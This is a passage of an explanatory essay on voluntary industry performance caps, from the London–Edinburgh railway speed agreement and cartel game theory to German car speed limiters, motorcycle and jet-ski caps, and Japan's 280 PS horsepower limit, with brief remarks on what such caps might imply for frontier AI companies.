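# Voluntary industry caps on product performance: why they held or collapsed, and what they imply for frontier AI

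## What a voluntary performance cap is and when rivals can keep one

From 1896 until the early 1930s, the railway companies that ran express trains between London and Edinburgh kept to an agreed minimum journey time. They worked two competing routes, along the east and west coasts of Britain, and had raced each other in the summers of 1888 and 1895. Then an overnight express took a curve at Preston much too fast and derailed, killing one person, and the companies agreed to the minimum to reassure the public.

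A voluntary performance cap, or voluntary cap for short, is a limit on how fast, powerful, durable or dangerous a product may be, which competing firms keep without a law requiring it. Makers of cars, motorcycles and light bulbs have all had such caps, and proposals made in 2026 would have AI companies agree on limits to their most capable models. Much of the theory of why some caps last comes from the study of price-fixing, where firms are similarly tempted to cheat.

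Firms give something up under a cap only if it binds, meaning that it is set below the performance at least some of them would otherwise sell. The London–Edinburgh cap did bind. When Monkswell described it in *The Railways of Great Britain* (1913), the East Coast companies could not make the run in less than 7¾ hours, although one of their trains had done it in under 7½ hours in 1888. One of those companies, the North Eastern, was also running a train outside the agreement that covered the 44 miles from Darlington to York in 43 minutes. That train averaged about 61 miles an hour, compared with roughly 51 for the whole run to Edinburgh, though the Edinburgh figure includes stops, which exaggerates the difference.

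Better evidence comes from 1928, when the Flying Scotsman, the East Coast route's best-known train, began running non-stop. Brighton Toy Museum's *Flying Scotsman (train)* reprints a magazine report from that March saying that the non-stop train took about 8¼ hours, exactly as long as the train behind it, which stopped four times. The magazine's writer put "agreement" in quotation marks and called it alleged. Sources also disagree about the minimum journey time, so the exact terms are less certain than the fact that the trains ran slowly.

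A voluntary cap most closely resembles a price cartel. Members of a cartel agree on what to charge, how much to sell or which customers to leave to each other, while firms under a performance cap can still undercut one another and compete for every customer. Either arrangement may violate competition law. A technical standard, such as a track gauge or the shape of a plug, also narrows what firms make, but a firm that departs from a standard usually hurts itself because its product no longer fits anyone else's. Caps need policing, which standards mostly do not, because a firm that departs from a cap usually gains.

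Unlike a voluntary cap, a law lets the state punish firms that exceed the limit. It also covers outsiders, meaning firms that could make the product but never joined any agreement. A treaty is a promise between governments. No higher authority can enforce it, so governments face much the same mutual suspicion as firms do, but each government can pass laws that bind every company on its territory, while a firm can bind only itself.

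### Why a firm may want a cap and also want to break it

Racing was expensive for the railways. By the last night of the 1895 race to Aberdeen, the West Coast companies had cut their train to three carriages and had to run a slower train behind it for everyone else. The winning train arrived before five in the morning, which was no use to its passengers. All the companies would have been better off running ordinary trains at ordinary hours. Yet that July the chairman of the North British Railway, one of the East Coast partners, had telegraphed his general manager that the best policy was to beat the rival at any cost.

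Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Take two firms, with these invented profits per period for one of them:

| | Rival keeps the cap | Rival exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the cap** | 10 | 3 |
| **Firm exceeds the cap** | 15 | 6 |

If the rival keeps the cap, the firm earns 15 by exceeding it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival exceeds the cap, the firm earns 6 by exceeding it too and 3 by keeping it. Exceeding the cap pays more either way, and the same is true for the rival, so both exceed it and earn 6 each instead of the 10 each they would earn by keeping it. If the firms met only once, neither would have a reason to keep a promise to hold back unless someone enforced it.

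Rivals usually meet again, though, and a firm that expects to face the same competitors next year has to consider how they will respond. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, summarise the economist James Friedman's 1971 argument that a pact can hold without a court or contract if every firm responds to suspected cheating by permanently abandoning restraint. If firms care enough about future profits, each loses more from the end of restraint than it gains from cheating. The threat is believable because once a rival is exceeding the cap, a firm does better to race (6) than to keep holding back (3).

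### The condition for a cap that enforces itself

How much firms must care about the future depends on how long a cheat can go unpunished. A version of Friedman's argument with a delay built in needs five quantities:

- C is a firm's profit per period while everyone keeps the cap.
- D is its profit per period while it defects, meaning that it exceeds the cap while the others keep it.
- P is its profit per period once everyone races.
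- d is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit a period from now. A firm with d = 0.9 treats 100 next period as worth 90 now. A firm that may go bankrupt or leave the market has a lower d.
- L is the detection lag, the number of periods before rivals learn of the defection and respond.

A firm that keeps the cap for ever earns C + dC + d²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − d). A firm that defects earns D for L periods and P in every period after that. Its total is

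D(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + d^L × P/(1 − d).

Keeping the cap is at least as good as defecting when C ≥ D(1 − d^L) + d^L × P. Rearranged, the condition is

**d^L ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).**

The top of the fraction is the extra profit from each period of undetected defection. The bottom is how far the defector's profit falls once rivals respond. A cap is easier to keep when the fraction is small, when firms are patient (d close to 1) and when the lag is short.

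With D = 15, C = 10 and P = 6, the fraction is 5/9, or 0.556. At d = 0.9, a five-period delay gives 0.9⁵ = 0.590, which is above the fraction, and a six-period delay gives 0.531, which is below it. Rivals must therefore detect and answer a defection within five periods for the cap to hold. Keeping the cap is worth 100 in total, while defecting is worth 96.9 with a five-period delay and 102.2 with a six-period delay. Less patient firms need faster detection. At d = 0.8 the longest tolerable delay is two periods, and at d = 0.5 the cap fails even if rivals respond after one.

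If the race is milder, so that P is 9 instead of 6, the fraction becomes 5/6, or 0.833, and only a lag of one period passes. Firms that do not mind competing have little to fear from a return to competition, so the threat of it does little to deter them from breaking the cap. An industry in which racing ruins everyone is therefore better placed to keep a cap.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee a cap, either. If every firm expects the others to race, racing is still each firm's best choice, so one industry can keep a cap while another with identical numbers races. The condition shows only where a cap could survive once firms have agreed on one and expect each other to keep it.

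### Reading an industry through the formula

The table changes one fact about the industry at a time and keeps d at 0.9. The figures are again invented, and only the direction in which they change matters.

| Situation | D | C | P | Fraction | Longest lag that still deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 | 10 | 6 | 0.556 | 5 periods |
| Racing costs little | 15 | 10 | 9 | 0.833 | 1 period |
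| Twice as many firms | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0.833 | 1 period |
| An outsider takes sales from those who keep the cap | 15 | 8 | 6 | 0.778 | 2 periods |
| A race would bring a costly law | 15 | 10 | 2 | 0.385 | 9 periods |
| A milder cap | 10.5 | 10 | 9 | 0.333 | 10 periods |

Adding firms makes restraint harder to sustain because each firm gets a smaller share of the profits from it, while a lone defector can still sell as much as its factories can make. Stigler (1964) reached a similar conclusion in *A Theory of Oligopoly* by treating the policing of a cartel as a problem of information. He calculated how much business a secret price-cutter could win before rivals grew suspicious. In one case, with 100 regular buyers who each have a 90 per cent chance of returning to their usual seller, the cheat can take extra sales of about 4 to 5 per cent from each rival undetected, whether there is one rival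 or nine. The cheat's total gain therefore grows from about 4 per cent of normal sales with one rival to nearly 50 per cent with nine. If the nine compare records, the gain drops to about 29 per cent, which is one reason for a cartel to want a trade association.

Stigler's evidence on the number of firms is thin. Among 17 American industries, the more concentrated ones tended to earn higher profits, but Stigler conceded that any theory in which competition rises with the number of firms would predict that.

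Visibility affects L. In Stigler's formula for secret price cuts, if each customer who is offered one has a 1 per cent chance of letting a rival hear of it, the chance that some rival hears is 63 per cent after 100 offers and 99.996 per cent after 1,000. Secret cuts are therefore more likely to leak when there are many small buyers than when there are a few large ones. Performance should be easier to monitor than price, since a rival can often buy the product and test it, and Stigler listed product quality among the forms of competition that leave visible traces. A train timetable is close to the ideal case for detection. When the Midland Railway, which had a longer third route to Edinburgh, advertised a faster train in 1901, the North Eastern responded by speeding up, in breach of the 1896 agreement. The West Coast side also put on fast runs, and within days everyone had backed down.

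Stigler's optimism depended on firms being able to agree on what counts as restraint, which is easier for some subjects than for others. Stigler gave lobbying for a favourable law as an example of a clear common policy, and choosing directions for research as an example of a vague one. A minimum journey time is one number that anyone with a watch can check. If firms cannot agree on how to define what they are capping, each can believe that it has kept its word.

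The loss from a race is D − P, which includes the effect of anything the government might do in response. If an open race would provoke a strict law, P falls and the cap becomes easier to keep, even before any such law passes. Outsiders make the cap harder to keep. An outsider that sells above the cap takes customers from the firms that keep it, which lowers C towards P. Once C reaches P, the members gain nothing from restraint, and monitoring cannot save the pact. The railways faced little competition of this kind because the Midland's route was long and hilly, and a newcomer would have had to build a main line to Scotland.

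Some members of a pact can also gain more than others by breaking it. Monkswell understood the North Eastern to be less attached to the agreement than its partners, and thought its managers had noticed how weak a railway looks when it withholds a service it could easily offer. The condition has to hold for each member separately, so the pact's strength depends on the firm with the most to gain from breaking out.

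The last row of the table follows another of Stigler's observations. He argued that conspirators who detect cheating slowly must set prices only a little above the competitive level, so that cheating gains little. For a performance cap, that means setting the limit close to what firms would sell anyway. The temptation to go slightly further then shrinks faster than the benefit of the pact. A cap that lasted for decades may therefore have lasted because it restricted firms very little. Stigler also warned of a bias in the other direction in the historical record, because price conspiracies that collapse are more likely to come to light than those that succeed.

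### When the defector keeps its lead

All of this assumes that rivals can win back what the defector gained. Railways could do so quickly, since a company that lost the race on Monday could attach fewer carriages on Tuesday to go faster. In other industries, the first firm to break the cap may permanently keep part of its advantage through patents, customers who do not switch back, or experience that its rivals have had no chance to acquire.

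Let R be what the defector earns per period after its rivals have responded as fully as they can. R replaces P in the condition, which becomes d^L ≥ (D − C)/(D − R). If the defector keeps a modest lasting lead, so that R = 8, the fraction rises from 0.556 to 0.714 and the longest tolerable lag falls from five periods to three. If R is 11, the fraction is 1.25, and no discount factor satisfies the condition because d^L is never greater than 1. Neither patience nor instant detection helps in that case, because the firm earns more after punishment than the 10 it earned under the cap. An AI company whose models speed up its own research might be in this position.

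Green and Porter avoided the difficulty by making stability over time the first condition for applying their model. They thought American rail freight in the 1880s fitted the model well. It does not fit an industry well if one breakthrough can change the ranking of firms. A temporary lead is less serious because it has the same effect as a longer detection lag. If rivals discover the faster product at once but need three years to build their own, L is three years.

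### Races that nobody started

In the formula, rivals either know about a defection or do not, but often they have only hints, such as a fall in their own sales, which may have an innocent cause. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the problem to playing dice with someone who may be using a loaded die. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds might blame bad luck for 20 losses in 50, but would leave the game after 400 losses in 1,000.

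Any rule for detecting cheating will sometimes flag an innocent firm. In Stigler's main calculation, a firm infers cheating when it loses unusually many regular customers and one rival gains unusually many of them. He set the two thresholds so that both events would happen together by chance about one time in ten. Stricter thresholds would cause fewer false alarms but would let a real cheat take more customers before anyone reacted.

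Green and Porter modeled firms that accept this and plan for it. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not its rivals' output or the strength of demand, so it cannot tell whether a low price means that a rival has oversold or that demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then return to restraint.

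No firm in the model ever cheats. Each can work out that the others have no reason to, so when the price drops, they all know that weak demand is the cause. They start a price war anyway, because if they trusted each other and let a low price pass, cheating would go unpunished and become profitable.

These false alarms cost money. If q is the chance of one in any normal period and each war lasts T − 1 periods, the value of belonging to the pact in their model, written in the symbols used above, is

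P/(1 − d) + (C − P)/(1 − d + q(d − d^T)).

As an illustration, Green and Porter used a 2.5 per cent chance of a price war starting each week and wars of ten weeks. That gives roughly one war a year, which is close to estimates for the 1880s rail freight cartel. In the starting case (C = 10, P = 6, d = 0.9), those two figures reduce the value of the pact from 100 to 94.9. The threat of a war deters cheating only if cheating shows up clearly enough in the price. One period of cheating earns an extra 5 and a war costs a firm about 20, so cheating has to raise the chance of a war by at least roughly 24 percentage points.

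How far this lesson applies to performance caps depends on what rivals can observe. Green and Porter noted that price wars would never occur if firms had accurate information, and a published timetable nearly provides it. Information becomes noisy again when firms exceed the cap in secret, or when stated and real performance differ, as they did under the Japanese horsepower limit. The model also implies that a burst of racing is weak evidence that a firm cheated, and even weaker evidence that the agreement has collapsed. Green and Porter made the same point against economists who treated every price war as the collapse of a cartel.

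### Competition moves to whatever the cap leaves free

Firms that cap one feature still want customers as much as before, so they may compete on something the cap doesn't cover. The agreement that ended the 1888 railway race limited how fast trains could run to Edinburgh. In 1895 the companies raced to Aberdeen, which West Coast trains reached without passing through Edinburgh.

The company also competed on comfort. Its non-stop train of 1928 could not arrive earlier than its predecessors, but according to the reports that Brighton Toy Museum reprints, it had a hairdressing saloon, a ladies' retiring room with an attendant, and a newsman who walked the corridors with that day's books. *Flying Scotsman* (McLean, 2016) adds a Louis XV-style restaurant, a cocktail bar, and trials of cinema and radio on board. McLean does not connect any of this with the speed agreement. The company advertised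 inventively and might have hired a hairdresser anyway, but because it could not compete on speed, it had fewer ways to make its train stand out.

Economists call it semicollusion when firms restrain themselves on some decisions and compete on others. Steen and Sørgard's (2009) survey, *Semicollusion*, includes cases where firms compete on price and collude on something else, as they do under a performance cap. In most of the models discussed here, firms instead collude on price or output and compete in investment, so the results apply to caps by analogy. Fershtman and Gandal (1994) argue in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion* that judging such a pact requires counting its effect on rivalry in capacity and research. Firms may spend what the pact saves them on this rivalry, and even end up poorer than if they had competed on everything. Brod and Shivakumar (1999) reply in *Advantageous Semi‐Collusion*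 with a model where research findings leak from one firm to another. In their model, a pact on output can leave firms and consumers both worse off or both better off.

This spending lowers C. If each firm puts 3 of its 10 into hairdressers and cocktail bars, and would not do so in an open race, the fraction rises from 0.556 to 0.889, and rivals must answer a defection within a single period. The pact can still hold, however. Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, asked whether long-run rivalry in investment would destabilise an agreement on prices. After they narrowed down which outcomes counted as reasonable play, only one remained, and in it the agreement held.

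## Capping speed to head off a law: German cars and fast motorcycles

Firms that race each other may provoke the government into passing a strict law, and an industry that expects this can try to prevent it by adopting a milder limit of its own. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett formally modeled this motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998, final version 2000). They wrote about pollution but thought the basic story applied more broadly.

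Their model has three stages. Firms first choose how much, if at all, to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, the firms lobby back, and the strictness of the law depends on how hard each side lobbies. Finally, the firms make and sell their products under whatever limits apply.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict law would be worth 30 to the public and that winning it would take a campaign costing 12. If the industry does nothing, the public gains 18 by campaigning. If the industry adopts a cap worth 20 to the public, the law would add only 10, which is less than the campaign would cost. The cap must be worth at least 18 to prevent the campaign. If the campaign would cost 35, nobody would campaign, so firms would have no reason to adopt a cap. If it would cost only 1, the cap would have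 to be worth 29, almost as much as the law, and firms may prefer to risk the law.

In the full model, Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms restrain themselves when the threat of a law is real but hard for the public to carry out. Firms can head off a law in more situations if they coordinate, presumably because a firm acting alone pays for protection that all its rivals also get.

For evidence, they looked at 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not then restrict. Factories released 40 per cent less of them in 1992 than in 1987, and releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The researchers used membership to measure the threat of regulation and allowed for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join. But states with more conservation group members probably also have more customers and neighbours who dislike polluters, so fear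 of a law may explain only part of the pattern.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* provides more direct evidence from experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less keen on strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A firm that refuses to join may therefore leave the others with less political protection as well as fewer sales.

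In the model, firms cannot reverse their restraint, because they have built it into their factories or staked their reputation on it. But a speed limiter is only a setting in a car's electronics. If the threat of a law keeps the limit in place, firms will probably raise it once the threat fades.

### Where the 250 km/h limit came from

For decades, most of the fastest German saloons were limited to 250 km/h (155 mph), regardless of engine power. Popular accounts usually trace this limit to the 1970s. According to The Truth About Cars' *German Speed Limits*, Mercedes, BMW and Audi agreed on the figure when the Green Party wanted speed limits on the autobahn. Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* repeated the story in 2026, although the Greens did not form a national party until 1980.

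The story may have grown because someone misdated a 2006 dispute to the 1970s. Autocar India's *The curious case of the 250kph speed limiter* says that a transport minister of the 1970s turned down a 120 km/h limit despite wanting lower carbon emissions, and that unrestricted autobahns made up only about 2 per cent of German roads. This closely matches a dispute of December 2006 that The Truth About Cars covered at the time. The head of Germany's environment agency had called for a limit of 75 mph (120 km/h). The transport minister, Wolfgang Tiefensee, replied that he wanted lower emissions but not a general limit, and his side cited the same 2 per cent.

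A more credible account comes from the trade paper Automotive News Europe, which reported in about 2005 that BMW had started the limit in 1987 with the 12-cylinder 7 Series, to head off efforts to impose a speed limit on the autobahn. Mercedes, Audi and others followed, but Porsche did not. Just Auto and European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters* both carried this report, so they count as one source. *Why 155 MPH Became The Top Speed For So Many Cars* (Anschutz, 2026) also places the agreement in the 1980s.

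The car fits the later date. BMW Group Classic's *BMW 750i (E32)* gives October 1987 as the start of production and 250 km/h as the top speed, which an old magazine article in the Zwischengas archive calls "limited". The Los Angeles Times (1988) said that BMW's V12, and one that Mercedes was about to launch, could potentially exceed 180 mph (about 290 km/h).

Whether the companies ever made an agreement is less clear. Mercedes and Audi may have struck a bargain with BMW, or they may simply have copied it, and no written agreement has come to light. According to another article in the Zwischengas archive, BMW had raised the limiter on one of its eight-cylinder cars from 240 to 250 km/h, so 250 was not its only setting. Most likely, BMW acted first in 1987 and its rivals followed over the next few years, with or without a formal agreement.

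### Did it keep a speed limit off the autobahn?

German politicians were arguing about speed limits in 1987. Road deaths had risen to almost 9,000 the year before, after several years of decline. In a parliamentary debate on 26 June, about four months before the 750i went into production, the Greens demanded a limit of 100 km/h on autobahns (Deutscher Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 11/21*, 1987). The Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, backed a European Commission proposal for 120 km/h. One of them pointed out that Rita Süssmuth, a minister from the governing Christian Democrats, had called for a speed limit the previous weekend.

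However, the transport minister, Jürgen Warnke, told parliament that the government was still not considering a general speed limit. It had already run a large trial of a 100 km/h limit on stretches of autobahn in 1984 and 1985, mainly to measure exhaust emissions, and concluded that the results gave no reason for a general limit. Answering another set of questions from the Greens, the government again ruled out a general limit and defended the advisory speed of 130 km/h that had applied since 1978 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Allgemeines Tempolimit*, 1991).

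Nobody in the 1987 debate mentioned a limit set by carmakers, although ministers and their allies had good reason to point to an industry that was restraining itself. This omission would be stronger evidence if the 750i had already been on sale and rivals had copied its limiter. A better reason to doubt that the cap headed off a law is that it offered campaigners almost nothing. One speaker cited an average autobahn speed of 127 km/h in 1986, and the proposed limits were 100 and 120 km/h, so a cap of 250 km/h left nearly every driver unaffected. In the model, firms head off a law by giving the public much of what the law would give it, which this cap did not do.

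The cap also does not seem to have been holding back a law, because none followed when it loosened. Carmakers were already selling faster cars by 2005, yet Tiefensee rejected the call for a limit the following year. Perlberg (2020), in *Germany's freedom from speed limits may be running out of road*, described decades of debates that all ended without one, and long stretches of autobahn still have no general limit. A law did come close enough at times to worry people. The Los Angeles Times reported in *A Brake on Speed Demons* (1992) that one "finally looms".

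The limiter was therefore probably not the main reason that no law was passed. BMW's decision was still reasonable. In 1987 the company could not know how the politics would turn out, and a luxury saloon that could do 290 km/h would have given campaigners a strong example. Even if the risk of a law was small, guarding against it only meant giving up speed that hardly anyone used.

### How the limit loosened

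By about 2005 the carmakers were dropping the limit on some cars without announcing it. Just Auto reported that Mercedes would reprogram cars from its AMG performance division to 280 km/h for customers who asked, or to 300 km/h if the engine was supercharged or turbocharged. Audi had sold a few cars set to 280 km/h as a test, without publicizing it. BMW insiders expected some models from its M division to reach up to 320 km/h, and a BMW board member stressed that the division was a separate company. Ordinary Mercedes and BMW cars were to stay at 250 km/h.

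This arrangement suited the makers better than abolishing the cap, which would have given every customer the extra speed. As long as most cars are limited to 250 km/h, a company can offer its keenest customers a higher limit as something special, perhaps for a price.

Porsche did much to undermine the limit. Its six-cylinder Boxster, with 239 horsepower, could reach 256 km/h and overtake bigger, more expensive cars that had reached their limiters, which one German executive called ridiculous. European Rubber Journal noted that few people bought the fastest cars but the profit on each was high, so the makers were being embarrassed in front of some of their most valuable customers. Many owners had also replaced their engine-control chips, and an industry analyst said that the limit had existed only on paper for years.

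Lexus, Toyota's luxury brand, also planned to sell cars without limiters, but its executives said they were waiting for Audi to go first. The first firm to break a pact normally gains most, but Lexus seems to have cared more about avoiding blame. That would make sense if firms kept to the pact mainly because the first to break it would get bad publicity, a deterrent that disappears quickly once another firm has taken the blame.

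The timing does not fit the fading-threat prediction neatly. The government had been ruling out a speed limit since before the first limited BMW reached customers, yet the cap lasted almost two decades. More powerful engines and an outsider that exploited the cap explain its decline better than any change in autobahn politics.

### The 300 km/h motorcycle

Motorcycle makers raced each other more openly. In the late 1990s Honda and Suzuki competed to sell the fastest production bike, and Suzuki's original Hayabusa, launched in 1999, reached 194 mph (312 km/h). By 2000 Suzuki had limited it to 186 mph (299 km/h), and several rivals adopted the same limit. Enthusiasts have long said that the makers had a gentlemen's agreement because they feared regulation.

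A reporter for SlashGear's *The Unspoken Rule* asked the manufacturers whether they had agreed to limit speeds. Yamaha's spokesperson had no information about any agreement. Suzuki replied that most bikes have a 186 mph limiter but would not say why. Only Ducati confirmed an agreement: "An informal agreement was reached to avoid speeds exceeding 300 km/h." Ducati said some firms limited their bikes, some only stopped their speedometers from showing higher speeds, and some ignored the agreement.

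The makers probably had some kind of understanding, given Ducati's statement and the sudden halt in top speeds at 299 km/h. Their motive is less certain. Ducati said the makers considered the pursuit of top speed impractical and dangerous, but it did not mention governments. The reporter found no hard evidence for a rumour that BMW had arranged the talks.

The first obvious breach came in 2007, when the Italian firm MV Agusta named a motorcycle after its top speed of 312 km/h, though MV Agusta may never have joined the agreement, which would make it an outsider like Porsche. BMW now lists two models at 188 and 189 mph, slightly above the cap. Ducati's flagship has no limiter, and its display shows dashes above 299 km/h while the bike keeps accelerating. Kawasaki's supercharged road bikes do seem to stop at 299 km/h, and a rider who had tested one described hitting the limit.

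### The Coast Guard and the jet ski

The American cap on the speed of personal watercraft (jet skis) is much better evidence of firms restraining themselves to avoid regulation, because the regulator has described the deal. *Safety Recommendation* (1998), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reported that manufacturers were selling about 200,000 of these craft a year and that deaths on them were rising while recreational boating deaths overall were falling. It also reported that new models could do nearly 70 mph straight from the factory. In April 1999 the NTSB (1999) praised the Coast Guard and the industry for a voluntary plan to limit speed.

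A Coast Guard letter of November 1999 set a limit of 65 mph and allowed another 2 mph for variation in production. Powersports Business' *Flirting with the speed limit* (2006) reported that the manufacturers never unanimously accepted or signed it. Jeff Hoedt, the Coast Guard's head of boating safety, nevertheless described an informal agreement "whereby we have not imposed the manufacturer's standards upon personal watercraft", and said that a craft that broke the limit would lead the agency to reconsider.

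Unlike the German car and motorcycle limits, the limit on personal watercraft came with a test, in which the craft had to carry a 200-pound rider and full tanks of fuel and oil on calm water. When magazines clocked a Sea-Doo model at more than 65 mph, the Coast Guard bought one, ran it in both directions to cancel out the wind, and measured no more than 63 mph. The magazines had used light riders and little fuel. A maker could therefore keep the agreement and still get publicity for higher speeds, but the Coast Guard could check whether it had complied.

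The limit has lasted. SAE, an engineering standards body, has since written the 65 mph figure and its 2 mph allowance into a standard that cites the 1999 agreement. *What Is The Fastest PWC On The Market?* (Hemmel, 2015) found that makers programmed their most powerful models to peak at about the same speed, and that buyers had become more interested in acceleration. Owners who want to go faster can fit an override module, which voids the warranty. With a few other parts, the module adds 3 or 4 mph to one Kawasaki.

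The Coast Guard could impose a rule and had told the manufacturers what would lead it to do so, which was a more specific threat than the German carmakers ever faced. But the watercraft case does not prove that the Coast Guard would have imposed a rule if the manufacturers had not adopted the limit, since an agency may threaten a rule it is not prepared to impose.

### Volvo's limit

In 2020 Volvo began limiting every new car it sold to 180 km/h (112 mph), far below the German cap, without asking its rivals to do the same. It said the limit went beyond any legal requirement and served its goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries. InsideEVs quotes the company as willing to act "even if this means losing potential customers".

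Motor1's *Tuners Have Already Fiddled With Volvo's 112-MPH Top Speed Limiter* reports that some customers threatened to cancel their orders and that the German tuning firm Heico Sportiv set to work on removing the limiter. carsales' *All Volvo cars now limited to 180km/h* adds that Volvo resisted pressure from German buyers but was thought to have considered an even lower limit. The cap appears to remain in place. An undated Volvo support page gives a top speed of 180 km/h, and there seems to be no news of Volvo dropping the limit.

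Volvo's speed cap needs no monitoring or punishment because it does not depend on what other carmakers do. Volvo has marketed its cars on safety for decades, so the cap also works as advertising. A carmaker whose customers mostly want acceleration could not expect the same benefit, which may be why Volvo's example has not led to a general limit.

### How much speed the caps withheld

| Cap | Limit | Speed available without it | Difference |
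|---|---|---|---|
| German cars | 250 km/h | More than 290 km/h (V12 saloons, 1988) | More than 40 km/h |
| Motorcycles | 299 km/h | 312 km/h (first Hayabusa) | 13 km/h |
| Personal watercraft | 65 mph, plus 2 | Nearly 70 mph (1998) | 3 to 5 mph |
| Volvo | 180 km/h | 250 km/h (limit on German rivals) | Up to 70 km/h |

All four caps bind in the sense that at least some products could have gone faster, but they differ in how much speed they withhold and how many people could use it. The German limit withheld a lot of speed, but only from people on an unrestricted and nearly empty autobahn. The Los Angeles Times described one of them, the racing driver Klaus Ludwig, who took his Mercedes to 155 mph between Frankfurt and Bonn on clear nights. Volvo's 180 km/h cap affects more drivers, since ordinary cars can reach that speed on a German motorway, though it makes no legal difference in countries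 with lower limits. The watercraft cap withholds the least in absolute terms, only a few miles an hour, but riders could use that extra speed on any calm, open water.

Buyers may also pay for speed they never use. An owner who drives at 130 km/h can still enjoy knowing that the car could do 300, and resent being passed by a Boxster. The makers' loss was concentrated in this small, profitable group of buyers, and it grew as engines improved while the limit stayed at 250 km/h. By 2005 some of the limited cars could have exceeded 300 km/h. Unsurprisingly, the makers lifted the limit first on their most expensive performance models and kept it on ordinary saloons.

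## Stated power and real power: the Japanese horsepower limit

Japanese carmakers kept two caps on their fast cars. One was a device that cut off the fuel at 180 km/h (112 mph), so the car could go no faster. The other limited only the engine power that makers declared, to 280 PS (metric horsepower, equal to 276 hp). For about 15 years, cars with very different engines had the same official power, and many probably produced more.

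The speed limiter is the older of the two limits. The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008) traces it to the mid-1970s, when police and government were worried about bosozoku, street gangs who sped around in cars and on motorcycles. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA), the carmakers' trade body, suggested that its members fit a limiter at 180 km/h and end their speedometers at the same speed. The highest legal speed in Japan was 100 km/h, so the limiter did not affect law-abiding drivers there.

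The speed limiter lasted longer than the power cap. Minutes of a government road-safety committee, the Cabinet Office's *第２回 高速度違反による交通事故対策検討会 議事録（案）* (2009), record that cars were still limited to 180 km/h and mopeds to 60. According to the minutes, Japanese law had also once required a speed warning, a chime that sounded at about 105 km/h, but imported cars lacked it, so it disappeared from Japanese cars too. The committee saw little benefit in extending the fixed limiters on heavy trucks to other vehicles, according to the chapter of its interim report titled *最高速度違反による交通事故対策の現状と今後の動向等*. Many life-threatening crashes happened at 100 km/h or less, and some at 80 or less, speeds at which a limiter with a high setting has no effect.

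### How 280 PS became the limit

Japan's road deaths fell from 16,765 in 1970 to 8,466 in 1979, according to IATSS, a Japanese traffic-safety research association, but then rose again. The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*, which draws on the Japan Times, says that deaths passed 10,000 in 1988 and that the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association asked carmakers to limit engines to about 280 PS because it believed high speeds and road deaths were linked. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* dates the agreement to 1989 and adds that the carmakers wanted to prevent a horsepower war. Other accounts say it began in 1990.

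The 280 PS limit came from the new Fairlady Z, sold abroad as the 300ZX, which Nissan launched in July 1989. Nissan's *Fairlady Z 300ZX* entry for that model gives its power as exactly 280 PS. Setting the limit at the level of the most powerful car then on sale made agreement easier, because nobody had to withdraw or weaken a product. Rivals could still catch up with Nissan, and the cap would constrain manufacturers only when one of them had a stronger engine ready.

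The evidence for the transport ministry's role is weaker than the evidence for JAMA's request, which itself comes from press accounts written years later. Engineering Community's *15 Years at 276 HP*, a newsletter article, mentions political pressure and the prospect of stricter regulation, but names no official or document. Japanese ministries often steered industries through informal requests, a practice known as administrative guidance, and the transport ministry approved new car models before they went on sale. It could therefore have discouraged a 300 PS car without making a rule or leaving a public record.

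*Gentleman's Agreement removed* (GlobeCLK, 2004), a post on a Lexus owners' forum, claims that the limit was supposed to last three years, but that the makers kept it when the economy weakened because it saved them the cost of competing on power. The post cites no source. The motive is plausible, since Japan's boom ended in the early 1990s and firms short of money had reason to avoid that cost. The post also points out that buyers were moving to minivans, sport-utility vehicles and kei cars (a class of very small cars), which did not reach 280 PS anyway. The limit therefore did not affect most of what the makers sold.

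### What the engines really produced

The car people cite most often is the Nissan Skyline GT-R, especially the last version, the R34, which went on sale in 1999. Estimates of its real power vary. Garage Dreams' *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?* says dynamometer tests generally show 330 to 340 hp. Car Throttle reports over 350 hp for the R34 and about 300 hp for the R32, the 1989 version. The News Wheel cites a journalist who put a Skyline GT-R at about 320 hp.

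| Car | Declared in Japan | Other figure | Excess | Basis of the other figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyline GT-R (R32) | 276 hp | About 300 hp | 9% | Car Throttle, no test named |
| Skyline GT-R (R34) | 276 hp | 330–340 hp | 20–23% | Garage Dreams, unnamed dynamometer tests |
| Skyline GT-R (R34) | 276 hp | Over 350 hp | Over 27% | Car Throttle, no test named |
| Mitsubishi GTO | 276 hp | 320 hp | 16% | Mitsubishi's figure for the American version |

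None of the Skyline figures is very reliable. Carmakers state power at the engine, while most independent testers use rollers to measure it at the wheels, after the gearbox and axles have absorbed some of it. The testers then have to guess how much was lost. A reading of 280 hp at the wheels implies 311 hp at the engine if the tester assumes a 10 per cent loss, 329 hp at 15 per cent and 350 hp at 20 per cent. The choice of loss figure alone accounts for most of the disagreement about the R34's power.

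Owners also modify these cars. Engineering Community describes a small restrictor in a hose that kept turbocharger pressure in earlier GT-Rs at about 0.7 to 0.8 bar. Removing it often let the pressure rise to 0.9 or 1.0 bar, which increased power without any other changes. A used car with a missing restrictor would therefore give a high reading that is not evidence of its power when Nissan sold it. Bench tests of several unmodified engines would be convincing evidence, but these accounts do not mention any.

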